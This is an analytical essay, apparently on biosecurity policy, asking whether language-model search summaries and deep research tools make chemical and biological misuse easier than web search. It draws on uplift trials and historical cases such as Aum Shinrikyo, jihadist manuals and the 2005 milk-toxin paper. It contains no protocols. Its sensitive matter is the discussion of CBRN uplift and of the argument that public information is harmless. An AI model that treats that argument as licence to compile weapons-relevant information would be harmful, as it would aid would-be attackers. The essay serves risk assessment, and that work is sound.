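# Dual-use chemistry and biology in search results, and whether language model summaries make misuse easier

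## The question and the terms it needs

Much of what chemists and biologists publish is dual-use, meaning that it has legitimate uses but could also help someone cause serious harm. A paper on how a virus passes between hosts is useful to people who make vaccines, and might also be useful to someone who intends harm. Web search engines have listed pages with such information since the 1990s. Large language models are programs trained on huge amounts of text to write replies to requests. In the last few years, they have taken over part of the searcher's work by finding pages, condensing them and combining them into one answer. People disagree about whether this makes misuse easier than the pages alone did, and their arguments usually start from two short claims.

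One claim is that the information is all on the internet already. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that much or all of the dual-use knowledge in chatbot answers was "already available to anyone with above average search capabilities". A month later MITRE (2024), a non-profit that does research for the US government, judged chatbots to be on a par with ordinary web search "in certain circumstances". Both judgments concern models that are now two years old, but the claim is still common, including among AI companies. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that after scientists gave the *New York Times* transcripts of chatbots discussing biological weapons, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic responded that the outputs reflect public information and do not enable real-world harm.

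The other claim is that a model compiles the information for the user. In its 2023 safety document for GPT-4, which Lentzos and colleagues quote, OpenAI listed as a key risk the model's ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" and compile it so that a non-expert could follow. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, also saw the danger in combining legitimate science. However, the chatbot answers it checked contained no complete protocol and would have been most meaningful to a reader with training.

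These claims are compatible. Lentzos and colleagues wrote about people who search better than average, which leaves open how an average searcher would do, and OpenAI acknowledged that the information was public. The remaining dispute is about how much effort it takes to find, read and combine that information, and whether that effort was ever an obstacle. An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. If the claim about assembly is right, such a hazard can grow even when nobody has published a new fact.

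*Propaganda or Science*, a forum post about openly released models, proposes a stricter test, under which the risk counts only if a model can supply information that people cannot get by other means. Taken literally, this test rules out risk from any faithful summary, because such a summary contains nothing that its source pages lacked. A more useful version would be based on what a particular person could have achieved without the model, and how long it would have taken.

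### How a search engine works, and what a model changes

Google divides the work of its search engine into three stages. First, programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and download what they find. Indexing software then analyses each page, groups near-duplicates, picks one page to represent each group and stores the result in a database called the index, which Google says covers hundreds of billions of pages. When someone types a query, the engine finds matching pages in the index, ranks them by hundreds of factors, which may include the user's language, location and device, and returns a list of links. The user still has to open the pages, decide which to trust, notice what is missing and think of a better query.

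Search engines do not index every page. Site owners can block crawlers, pages behind a login are out of reach, and Google does not index everything it downloads. A document "on the internet" may therefore be on a public server but missing from the index, appear only for a query that no beginner would think to type, or appear at once but mean nothing to a reader without a degree. The claim that everything is already out there is strongest when it means only that the documents exist, but for someone who wants to use them, that matters less than being able to find and understand them.

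An AI search summary is an answer that a language model writes from retrieved pages, shown with the usual search links or instead of them. The best-known examples are Google's AI Overviews, which appear on the ordinary results page, and its AI Mode, which gives longer replies. Google describes two techniques behind them. In retrieval-augmented generation, Google's usual ranking systems fetch pages from its search index, and the model writes an answer from them, with links to supporting pages. In "query fan-out", the model issues further queries of its own. In Google's example, when a person asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, the system also searches for herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them.

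An AI answer can show a page as a supporting link only if the page is eligible for ordinary search results, but the model writes extra queries and reads the results for the user. According to Google's *AI features and your website*, these queries bring up a wider and more diverse set of links than a classic search, so some users see pages that their own queries would have missed. According to the same guide, AI Overviews often do not appear, because Google shows them only where it expects them to add something.

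A deep research system goes further by having a language model run many searches by itself, change course as it reads and write one long report from the results. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) describes a product that works for 5 to 30 minutes and draws on hundreds of sources. The company recommends it for finding niche information that would otherwise take visits to many websites. OpenAI Academy's *Deep research* (2025), a guide last updated in September 2026, recommends it for topics "where the relevant information is scattered across many sources". These are a vendor's descriptions of its own product, not measurements, but the ability they advertise, gathering scattered information, is the one that worries people about dual-use information.

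OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), which describes the product's tests and risks, treats combining information as a hazard in one field, privacy. It warns that scattered facts about a private person may reveal little individually but a great deal together. Facts about a person take almost no work to combine, but two half-understood laboratory methods may be useless together, so extending the warning to chemistry and biology requires separate evidence.

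### What "access to a language model" contains

A chatbot combines recall, summaries of retrieved pages, and interactive advice. In recall, the model answers from what it learned in training, without looking anything up. In interactive advice, the user reports what they tried and what went wrong, and the model suggests what to do next, possibly over weeks.

Developers can partly separate summaries of search results from recall and advice by switching off browsing, which leaves only the last two. OpenAI found that its o3 model did better on factual questions with browsing than without. In ordinary use the three are harder to separate, because a model that summarises five pages also draws on its training to choose among them, explain their vocabulary and fill gaps. The reader may be unable to tell which sentences came from the pages and which from the training. OpenAI had the same difficulty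 in testing, because a model that can look up the answers may score well on a test meant to show whether it can work them out.

The question here is whether summaries of search results make misuse easier, but much of the argument around it is about advice from language models. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls that sceptics in 2023 thought everything necessary was on Google and that language models added nothing. He replies that this was never true, because genomes are free to download but certain key steps and much practical know-how are not available that way. He fears a model that guides a person of average ability through a long process that keeps going wrong, much as technical support talks someone through fixing a computer. If he is right, that would answer the sceptics about chatbots, but it would do little to show that search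 summaries make misuse easier, because a system that only condenses web pages cannot retrieve know-how that the web does not hold.

Most trials test a language model's recall, summaries and advice together. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026) gave one group of untrained participants several language models to use as they liked, for up to 13 hours, and limited the other group to the internet. If the group with models does much better in such a trial, the gain may come from recall, summaries, advice or some mixture, and the result does not show how much each contributed. A null result is more informative about summaries than a positive one. If the models gave no advantage overall, each of these parts probably gave little, provided that the trial was large enough to detect a gain and that harm from one part, such as confident errors, did not cancel out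 help from another.

### Uplift, and three ways to report it

Uplift is the increase in what a person can achieve because of a given tool. The baseline is the set of tools the person is assumed to have anyway, here usually ordinary web search, and marginal uplift is uplift over a stated baseline. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) uses "uplift" for the extra ability with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons that a non-expert gains from a model, compared with public tools alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses it more loosely, for the ability of AI systems to do complex research tasks faster and with less human expertise. The difference matters because a system may be very capable and still give almost no uplift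 to someone who would have managed without it.

In a trial, the search-only group may use the web but no language model, and the model group may use language models, usually in addition to the web. AI Overviews now appear on ordinary results pages, so a search-only group that can see them is also getting a small amount of language model output, which will shrink the measured gap between the groups. Gupta and colleagues specify "a traditional search engine" for their comparison group. Laws and company policies word the comparison differently.

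Researchers running a trial also have to state whether they tested the model with its safeguards, which are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans that a provider applies. A test without safeguards shows what the model could do for a user, rather than what the public product does. This difference may explain why Anthropic joins other companies in denying that chatbot outputs enable real harm, while Amodei writes that, on measurements from mid-2025, models were perhaps "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Both statements can be true if the safeguards block most of the help.

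"Doubling or tripling" describes a ratio, which is only one way to report a result. In an invented trial, 20% of the search-only group and 50% of the model group succeed at a task. The ratio of the two rates is 2.5, and the difference is 30 percentage points. A third measure, the odds ratio, compares the groups' odds, meaning successes divided by failures. The odds are 20/80, or 0.25, in the search-only group and 50/50, or 1, in the model group, so the odds ratio is 4. All three numbers are accurate, but an odds ratio of 4 does not mean that the model group is four times as likely to succeed.

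The measures also come apart as the starting point changes. All the rates below are invented.

| Search-only success | Model-group success | Ratio | Gain in percentage points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 2.5 | 30 | 4 |
| 1% | 2.5% | 2.5 | 1.5 | about 2.5 |
| 60% | 90% | 1.5 | 30 | 6 |

If 1,000 people try, the top row means 300 additional successes and the middle row means 15, even though the chance of success triples in both. A claim that chances tripled is therefore little help in judging the danger without the original success rate.

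### Who is searching, and what stands between them and harm

The baseline also depends on the person. A novice is someone with little or no training in the relevant science, but studies set the cutoff differently. For biology, Gupta and colleagues required at least one completed college-level course in a relevant life science and excluded anyone with a degree in the field. For nuclear topics, they set no minimum. Their biology "non-experts" were therefore not complete beginners, and their results may not apply to people who have never taken such a course.

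Chan and colleagues suggest that partly trained people, with some university biology, may benefit more than novices because they can ask sharper questions and catch bad answers. Experts in the field would mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. Filippa Lentzos, in remarks to the *Guardian* relayed by Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, likewise describes AI in trained hands as an amplifier of existing expertise. Chan and colleagues expect states and well-funded groups to have a smaller relative gain because they start from a high level, yet a modest improvement there could matter more in absolute terms than a large one for a person working alone.

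The path from intention to actual harm has four stages, in rough order: information, materials, production and use. Gupta and colleagues divide the path for chemistry and biology more finely, into eight links. They made the early choices for their participants, so their trial does not measure how well people would choose for themselves. A summary of web pages directly affects the information stage, and affects the later stages only through what it tells the user about them. The overall chance of success is the chance of passing the first stage, multiplied by the chance of passing each later stage for those who reach it. Suppose half of those who try obtain the information they need, and 2% of these get through everything else. The overall rate is 1%. A perfect summariser that gave everyone the information would double the rate to 2%, a gain of one percentage point, if the later odds stayed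 the same.

It is harder to say whether the later odds would stay the same. Lentzos and colleagues argue that the skill to handle living organisms, which people acquire through long trial and error, is a higher barrier than getting hold of materials. Much of that skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or demonstration and which written instructions convey poorly. For example, a baker learns to feel when dough has been kneaded enough by kneading it, not by reading a recipe carefully. A summary of web pages can pass on only the part of a skill that someone has written down. Researchers disagree about how much tacit knowledge a weapon requires and whether a model can replace a teacher.

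## What open sources showed before language models

The argument that dangerous knowledge is public anyway predates both chatbots and Google. In 1995, after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, the US Senate held a hearing on bomb-making instructions circulating on the internet. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Hate Speech on Internet Called Protected by Constitution*, Frank Tuerkheimer, a law professor and former federal prosecutor, thought a ban would be futile. He said would-be attackers would worry about leaving a trace online and would go to a library instead, and he brought a Department of Agriculture manual as an example. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who wanted tighter controls, distinguished free speech from "teaching someone how to kill".

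Feinstein then proposed a ban on distributing such instructions with the intention or knowledge that someone would use them in a crime. House and Senate negotiators removed her ban from the final text of the 1996 antiterrorism act and ordered the attorney general to find out how much of this material the public could get.

### The Justice Department's survey

The US Department of Justice (1997) assigned a committee of its own lawyers and investigators from the FBI and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms to study published instructions for making weapons. Some members looked for instructions in libraries, in sales catalogues and on the internet, while others went through criminal files or reviewed the law. A search of the Library of Congress, which the committee called cursory, found at least 50 publications largely devoted to making weapons. The FBI's explosives unit had 48 underground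 publications in its library, all easy to buy. One member found more than 110 texts on bombs listed on a single website, where visitors could read and print each one.

The committee concluded that anyone who wanted to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction could "easily obtain detailed instructions". Its evidence supports this well for bombs and much less well for anything else. On nuclear weapons, the committee wrote only of books that "purport to provide information". Its list of printed sources includes little on chemistry and biology beyond a technical reference work on military agents and a handbook of poisons from a mail-order catalogue. All the texts on the website were about bombs. The conclusion went well beyond what the searchers had collected, so the survey does not prove that instructions for biological weapons were easy to find online in 1997.

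Instructions that can be found also don't necessarily work. The searchers wanted to see how easily they could obtain the material, and a count of titles doesn't distinguish an engineer's text from a teenager's. The best hints about quality come from two exchanges that the committee found in online discussion groups. In one, a participant asked for a recipe and got a detailed answer the next day, with a warning that it probably couldn't be made in a kitchen. In the other, a participant complained that he had nearly lost his arms following a recipe from the group.

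These two people easily found a recipe, but one of them either could not tell that it was dangerous to follow or did not know how to follow it safely. The exchanges also show that people could get advice on request long before chatbots, although they had to wait for a stranger to reply and had no reason to trust them.

### Manuals on jihadist websites

By the mid-2000s, researchers were more worried about jihadist websites, and some wanted to know whether the manuals there were any good. In *Does Intent Equal Capability?* (2005), Salama and Hansell complained that most studies of al-Qaeda dealt with what the group wanted, and that few had examined the merit of its production instructions. They set out to assess the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear instructions in the group's manuals and websites, and described a "wealth of technical information" on offer to potential supporters.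 They also noted that, according to most reports, al-Qaeda had researched the production of chemical agents but had not managed to turn them into weapons. The manuals may have been bad, but it is equally possible that their readers lacked skill, materials or time.

Stenersen (2008), in *The Internet*, examined what training material such sites held, who produced it and why. She worked at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and read the sites in Arabic. The largest collection she described had about 300 Arabic documents, totalling some 10,000 pages, and around 50 English books and articles. Its main subjects were conventional weapons, explosives and guerrilla tactics, so only part of it concerned chemistry and biology. The counter on its home page showed more than 390,000 visits by April 2007, but did not distinguish would-be attackers from journalists, police officers or researchers.

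Almost all of this material came from open sources. Much of it was drawn from US Army field manuals and the same kind of underground literature that the Justice Department found in the 1990s, while other texts came from veterans of the war in Afghanistan or from notes taken in training camps. Stenersen found few if any classified documents. One of the two that came closest was a restricted manual found in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, which US authorities later declassified and put on the internet.

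According to Stenersen, sympathisers made these collections by gathering everything they could find on a topic, tidying it up and reissuing it in a handy format so that others could get at it more easily. People were therefore assembling scattered public information for would-be attackers by hand at least two decades ago. Unlike an AI search summary, such a collection covers only the topics its compilers chose, so a reader with an unusual question might find nothing. The compilers also collected documents without condensing them, so a beginner facing 10,000 pages still has to work out which ones to read.

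The compilers had no obvious way to keep out bad material either. Their collection included a nuclear manual of nearly 800 pages by a forum member who claimed to have studied the subject on the internet for two years. It also mixed field manuals with the work of internet activists who had little or no battle experience. Stenersen also examined instruction videos, some of notably high quality. One set of related videos left out a necessary part of the process, and she thought an amateur without knowledge of chemistry would probably be unable to supply it.

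She concluded that the internet was a "resource bank" for people who had radicalised themselves, and that al-Qaeda was making no organised effort to train them there. Even a jihadist strategist who urged followers to use online manuals told them to make live explosives only under an experienced chemist. Some al-Qaeda supporters later tried to fill this gap with online courses. Stenersen (2013) found in *'Bomb-making for beginners'* that the courses attracted a lot of interest but few active participants. According to COJIT's *Improved terrorist practical learning potentials from internet-based platforms*, the written material later became better at teaching, which made self-study easier. Open sources were therefore already improving without language models, so a baseline from 2008 may be too low for a trial in the 2020s.

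Jihadica's *New Study of Jihadi WMD Chatter* (2009) reports that Stenersen and scientists at her institute assessed the quality and effectiveness of many of the recipes on the forums. This is the most direct test of whether the manuals worked, but the resulting report is exempt from public disclosure. The case for secrecy is obvious, since a beginner could learn from a public ranking which recipes to trust. But secrecy also means that outsiders argue about availability largely from counts of documents, because the people who have checked the contents are the least free to describe them.

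### Published, findable, recognisable, usable

A reader who finds published information still has to recognise that it is correct and be able to use it. Suppose the owner of an old boiler finds the manufacturer's repair manual online, along with three forum posts that disagree with it. The owner has to work out which of the four to believe, and also needs the tools, parts and skill to carry out the repair.

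The Justice Department and Stenersen left little doubt that a great deal of material had been published, and they showed that some of it could be found, at least by people who knew which websites or forums to visit. The injured man in the discussion group and the 800-page nuclear manual suggest that readers had difficulty recognising correct information, but neither study measured how often they got it wrong. They paid even less attention to whether readers could use the information. Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, attributes the limits on jihadist groups' use of these weapons mainly to a lack of technical capability and the difficulty of acquiring materials, and published information can only partly help with either.

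A language model might help someone judge a document as well as find it, if the model's judgement is sound. Any count of publications would therefore be less useful for assessing the effect of summaries than evidence that untrained people could already find the right pages, and tell them from the wrong ones, without much effort.

### RAND's tests of usefulness and uniqueness

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, several US agencies took maps and other location data off the web, and two federal mapping agencies asked the research institute RAND whether such data helped attackers. The resulting study used a method close to what people now call marginal uplift and was unusually explicit about each step, though it did not concern chemistry or biology.

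In *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004) first considered what an attacker would need to know, then what information was available. They surveyed 465 federal sources by searching more than 5,000 websites, and identified the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to describe sensitive sites. They also sampled more than 300 sources outside the federal government to see what an attacker could still learn if the federal data disappeared.

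The researchers tested each dataset for usefulness and uniqueness. A dataset was useful if it would help an attacker choose a target or plan an attack, and unique if the same information was not readily available from other sources or from looking at the place. Fewer than 6% of the 629 datasets, so at most 37, appeared useful. Less than 1%, so at most six, appeared both useful and unique, and agencies had already withdrawn those. The researchers found no dataset that was essential to an attack. Since they had sampled the datasets that looked most sensitive, these shares were probably smaller among all federal data.

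If the agencies had judged datasets only by their usefulness to attackers, they would have withheld several times as many. The uniqueness test provides a baseline by comparing what happens if an agency publishes a dataset with what happens if it doesn't. If an attacker could get an equally good map elsewhere, withholding the federal one adds almost no security. Baker and colleagues then added a third step, in which officials weigh any gain in security against the harm to legitimate users, such as fishing crews who need accurate charts and emergency services that need current maps. RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004) advises officials to ask whether the cost of withholding information is "greater than the benefit".

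The Center for Effective Government, a transparency group, used the findings to argue that agencies had been wrong to treat information only as a threat. That is a fair reading of the third step. The figures are weaker support for openness in general, because Baker and colleagues said they did not rule out attackers exploiting public data, now or in the future.

The test of uniqueness has the same flaw as the one in *Propaganda or Science* when applied to an AI search summary, since any faithful summary would pass as harmless. The word "readily" in RAND's question could fix this if it means easily available to the particular user. A team of researchers that works through 7,000 websites may call something readily available that one person with a laptop would never find. Under this reading, uniqueness depends on time and skill, and the test can detect the help that a summary gives. It still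 would not detect when two harmless datasets become useful together, which is the concern behind general theories of combined information.

### The 2005 paper on the food supply

Scientists and officials had a very similar argument over a paper by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University, who had modelled what would happen if someone deliberately contaminated the US milk supply with a toxin. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* planned to publish it on May 25, 2005. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the US health department, objected that it was a "roadmap for terrorists". The journal delayed it for about a month, then published it without substantive changes.

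Bruce Alberts, then president of the academy that publishes the journal, defended the decision in *Modeling attacks on the food supply* (2005), partly on the grounds that the information was already available. Reason's *Bioterrorism* quotes him as writing that all the critical information of use to a terrorist was "immediately accessible on the World Wide Web through a simple Google search". The magazine's writer tried a one-word search and found a medical journal's article on a related threat at the top of the results. This shows how quickly a person could reach the topic, but not that the same person would have found every input to the model or known that the inputs belonged together. Check (2005), in *Bioterror paper gets online*, attributes to Alberts, Wein and Liu the more cautious claim that much of the information was readily available.

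In reply, health department spokesman Marc Wolfson told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that there could be consequences from "this information being packaged the way it was" (*Federal officials fail at attempt to veil botulism report*, 2005). OpenAI had the same worry in 2023 about a model compiling public information, though in the 2005 case two academics had done the compiling. Wolfson gave no evidence that the packaging would help anyone, and Alberts's only evidence that it wouldn't was that the information was easy to find by searching.

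Alberts also argued that publication would make the country safer, because other scientists could criticise and improve the analysis and people outside a small circle of officials would learn from it. Wein hoped that it would push the government and industry to act. These benefits are slightly at odds with the claim that the paper added nothing for an attacker. If putting public facts together taught officials something they had missed, it could in principle teach an attacker something too. Both claims can be true if the paper's new content was mostly about consequences and defences, and if the paper did not help with the steps an attacker would find difficult.

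Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association raised another objection in the National Academies' *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply*. He was tired of debates that ended with someone declaring there was nothing new for terrorists to learn. In his view, the people to worry about included misguided or mentally ill citizens who might get the idea from news coverage. His point is about attention, since a fact can be easy to find for years without a particular person thinking to look for it. However, he represented an industry with a commercial interest in the issue, and his evidence is weak. He relied on copycat crimes such as carjacking, but quoted a criminologist who said the relationship between media coverage and copycat crime was unknown.

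According to Detlefsen, government scientists had studied the scenario in the 1950s, and they and later researchers had reached more reassuring results than the published work Wein relied on. Neither study was public. Milton Leitenberg, a security scholar at the University of Maryland with no stake in the dairy business, separately disputed several of Wein's assumptions, above all how easily a terrorist could obtain and use the toxin. If they were right, a Stanford professor working from the open literature got important things wrong and could not have discovered the errors from that literature. A language model that summarised the same pages would presumably repeat the same mistakes in confident prose.

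### Disputes over viruses

Later in 2005, scientists published the full genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, pieced together from preserved tissue and from a body buried in ice. American Scientist's *The Fear of the Known* describes the fear that publication might give bioterrorists a blueprint. The full sequence was plainly new information, so its defenders had to argue that it was worth the risk, and the people who approved publication seem to have relied much less than Alberts had on the argument that the information was already available. The journal *Science* consulted the heads of three federal health bodies, who thought that the study's benefits far outweighed its risks, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At the last minute, the health secretary insisted that the new National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity also review the paper, and the board agreed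 to publication.

The same was true of two experiments on H5N1 bird flu, in which laboratories in the United States and the Netherlands had produced strains that could spread between ferrets. In 2011 the advisory board asked journals to leave out details. Physics Today's *Dilemma of freedom vs security confronts science in a new way* quotes the *New York Times* as calling this the first such request by a government advisory board. The board was in effect separating the news that something was possible from the information needed to repeat it. Critics feared that the full papers might enable a malicious person or state to make a dangerous virus. Both papers came out in 2012.

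In 2018, researchers reported in *PLOS ONE* that they had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Defenders of the work used a version of the argument from availability, pointing out that scientists had already synthesised other viruses, so the result should have surprised nobody. Critics answered that a published success removes doubt about whether something can be done and leaves a record for others to follow. Such confirmation could plausibly add risk even when every expert had expected the result, because an outsider cannot easily tell an expert's reasonable expectation from a guess.

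A search summary resembles the milk paper much more than the H5N1 papers. It reports no new experiment, so any danger it adds must come from selecting and combining what others have published. The disputes over viruses are therefore poor precedents, although people often mention them together with the milk dispute. That dispute is the best precedent, but neither side tested its claim on anyone. Elisa Harris, an arms control analyst, told Check at the time that journals needed "real guidelines" for assessing such manuscripts.

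### What search engines take out

Search companies remove pages from their results, usually for reasons unrelated to weapons. They act on copyright complaints and court orders, remove images of child sexual abuse, and in Europe must consider requests from people who want old information about themselves delisted. They also push down pages they judge to be spam. None of these reasons would normally apply to a sound university page on toxins or viruses. A page removed from one company's results also stays online, where people can still reach it through another search engine or a direct link.

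US law gives search companies little reason to go further. In 1997 the Justice Department advised Congress that the First Amendment rarely lets the government punish people for spreading truthful, lawfully obtained information, even if it is dangerous. Congress eventually passed a narrower ban along the lines Feinstein had wanted. As the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains, it is a crime to teach or distribute instructions for explosives or weapons of mass destruction while intending them to be used in a federal crime of violence, or knowing that the recipient intends this. The ban would seldom cover a company whose search engine returns the same link to a chemistry student and an attacker, because the company usually doesn't know what either one plans to do.

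Most restrictions on dual-use information have therefore come from the publishing side, as when agencies withdrew their maps or a board asked journals to withhold details.

A researcher could test how much a beginner would have found through a search engine by auditing search results. Untrained people would write their own queries, and specialists would grade the resulting pages for accuracy and completeness, keeping the queries and grades confidential. The Justice Department began with libraries and a website, Stenersen with known forums, and RAND with lists of agencies, so none of them measured what an ordinary query brings up. The closest thing to such a measurement in the milk dispute was a journalist's one-word Google search.

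## What past attackers and weapons programmes did with written knowledge

Before language models arrived, nobody measured what untrained people could find by searching. However, records exist of groups and governments that tried to make chemical and biological weapons, and some of them had plenty of written material. For each attempt, one can ask whether a perfect summary of everything published would have changed the result. If the attempt would have failed anyway, missing information was not the only obstacle. The answers are judgements, since nobody can rerun the attempts, and they differ between chemistry and biology.

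### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group, started as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s and came to believe that it should hasten the end of the world. It is an unusually useful case because it pursued both chemical and biological weapons under the same leader and with the same money. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes its biological programme as the most extensive known outside a government. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in three other countries. It was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons.

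The cult released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and in the Tokyo subway in 1995. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), the two attacks killed 20 people and made thousands more ill. The cult's biological programme, which began no later than 1990, apparently harmed nobody despite repeated attempts.

Most of the detail about the cult's biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study led by a former US Navy secretary. The team interviewed former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Apparently nobody had questioned them closely about the programme before, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the weapons that had caused casualties. The account therefore relies heavily on what prisoners remembered many years later. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the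 study, still finds the causes of the programme's failure somewhat ambiguous.

The people in charge could read a scientific paper. The head of the biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology, and another senior member was a physician. But the programme worked with bacteria, which the virologist had not been trained to handle. At the launch of the study, Danzig said that "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab". He contrasted this with chemical weapons, where "if you're appropriately trained, you follow the recipe".

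Aum's success with sarin is evidence that written chemistry can be enough for trained people with money, a building and, as CNAS notes, equipment and materials that were readily available on the open market. It is weak evidence about what a novice could do with the same text. Even with trained chemists, the cult repeatedly failed to kill anyone with several other agents it made in small amounts. In the fall of 1994, when its large sarin plant was out of action, it tried to recruit Russian chemical-weapons engineers, apparently because it needed experienced people more than documents, but failed.

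*Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) attributes the cult's engineering failures to fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and a capricious leader, none of which is a lack of published information.

Bleek thinks the cult most likely failed in biology because it never had an organism that could do serious harm. Better-informed people might have noticed this, but Bleek also calls the failure "over determined", meaning that several obstacles would each have been enough to cause it. Even with a harmful organism, he thinks, the cult would probably have struggled with production, protecting its own members or delivery. A summary that solved one of these problems would have left the others unsolved.

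The cult also had good evidence that its product did not work. Its own tests showed no effect, and a member who fell into a tank of the supposed poison nearly drowned but never became ill. The cult used the material anyway. Its leaders habitually exaggerated their progress to please the founder, Shoko Asahara, and several times they panicked and shelved the work when the police took an interest. Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

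Danzig and colleagues speculate that Aum cult members may have been trying to repeat a result that other scientists had recently published. No concrete evidence confirms this, and Bleek thinks the members almost certainly lacked the ability to do it. If the speculation is right, they found a relevant paper and understood its claim but could not reproduce the result.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) argues that a language model might have helped Aum past an obstacle, because it can point out things that a user did not know to ask about, which a search engine does not do. The paper acknowledges that Aum also failed for other reasons. Its argument is strongest for people like Aum's virologist, whose partial training would let him understand and act on a correction. But this help is mostly advice about the user's own mistakes, which a summary of retrieved pages would provide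 only if the user's query happened to lead to it.

### What governments needed besides documents

Governments have had far more money and specialists. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) used the Soviet and US programmes to argue that gathering the relevant information and expertise does not guarantee a working biological weapon. Her 2014 book of the same name gives estimates for five programmes.

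| Biological programme | Duration | Estimated spending | Result, in her judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 60 years | $35 billion | Several traditional agents in weapons; engineered ones stayed exploratory |
| United States | 27 years | $700 million | A small arsenal |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassination only |
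| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | Failure at every stage |

"Limited success" is relative here. Lynn Eden points out in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of scholarly reviews of the book, that the Soviet Union produced biological agents by the ton. A programme can disappoint its managers and still be extremely dangerous. The table is better evidence that money and documents did not reliably produce results than that nobody could produce them.

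Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers from the two largest bioweapons programmes, the Soviet and the American. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she describes a Soviet virus facility founded in the 1970s. Its staff included leading specialists, but none had worked on weapons. They needed about five years to learn the work, even with weapons scientists from another facility teaching them. American scientists, who had no predecessors to learn from, told her they needed about two decades before they felt they knew enough about their agents.

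She attributes these delays to tacit knowledge. Biologists sometimes say their cells look happy. A colleague who has grown the same cells for years knows what they mean, but they would struggle to write it down. Following the sociologist Harry Collins, she divides such knowledge into two categories. Some of it could be put into words, but people have to work together before anyone notices that it needs saying. The rest is too complex or too unconscious to write down, and people can pass it on only by working together for a long time.

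The reviewers cite several of her examples. One of the two H5N1 bird flu experiments that alarmed the US biosecurity board in 2011 took ten years of preparation and four years of research, but the published article was eight pages long. Both superpowers suffered delays and repeated failures when they moved production between sites. Aum apparently lost know-how in the same way when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji. The documents could move with the work, so on her account the new sites lacked skills specific to the original team and place.

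She thinks biology is especially vulnerable to this because its raw material is alive. Living agents react to their surroundings and to how people handle them. Experience with one agent does not carry over well to another, so a group that switches agents after a failure almost has to start again. Weapons-specific skill matters in other fields too, and she cites research that civilian physicists took five to ten years to become nuclear weapons physicists. But chemical and nuclear programmes do not depend on organisms that change during the work, so her argument applies to chemistry only in a weaker form.

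Kathleen Vogel, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's closest collaborator, makes a related criticism of how governments assess the threat. According to the roundtable's summary, analysts use a "technological frame" that prioritises equipment and materials and leaves out the social setting in which people learn to use them. In Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, that setting includes management, trust between colleagues and the stability of a team. Secrecy makes all of these worse, because people who cannot talk freely have trouble learning from one another. A language model might help an isolated person with some of this, but summaries of published papers do not help a team whose members hide their failures from their manager.

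There are reasons to discount the state histories, though. Governments wanted weapons that would work reliably for an army, whereas a terrorist might settle for something much cruder. Discovering a result also takes longer than repeating it, so the 14 years behind the bird flu paper don't show how long a copier would need. The evidence is also old, since the US programme ended in 1969 and the Soviet one in the early 1990s. Eden asks whether the argument will still hold as newer methods automate parts of the work, and suggests finding out which tasks still depend on tacit skill.

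One of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's own anecdotes is also ambiguous. She asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could make a particular biological weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to describe the process from beginning to end. At each stage he thought of something else they would have to know or another specialist they would need, and he finally conceded that it was not so simple. Former US scientists did the same. This is good evidence that experts underestimate what they know, but it also suggests that they can put at least some of that knowledge into words when asked the right questions.

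Predictions that ignored these obstacles have done badly. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that after the Tokyo attack, several senior US politicians and scholars forecast a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja, 2015) notes that in 2008 a US commission predicted an attack, most likely biological, by 2013. The failure of these forecasts is consistent with the tacit knowledge argument, but it could also mean that few people with the necessary ability wanted to try.

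### The case against relying on tacit knowledge

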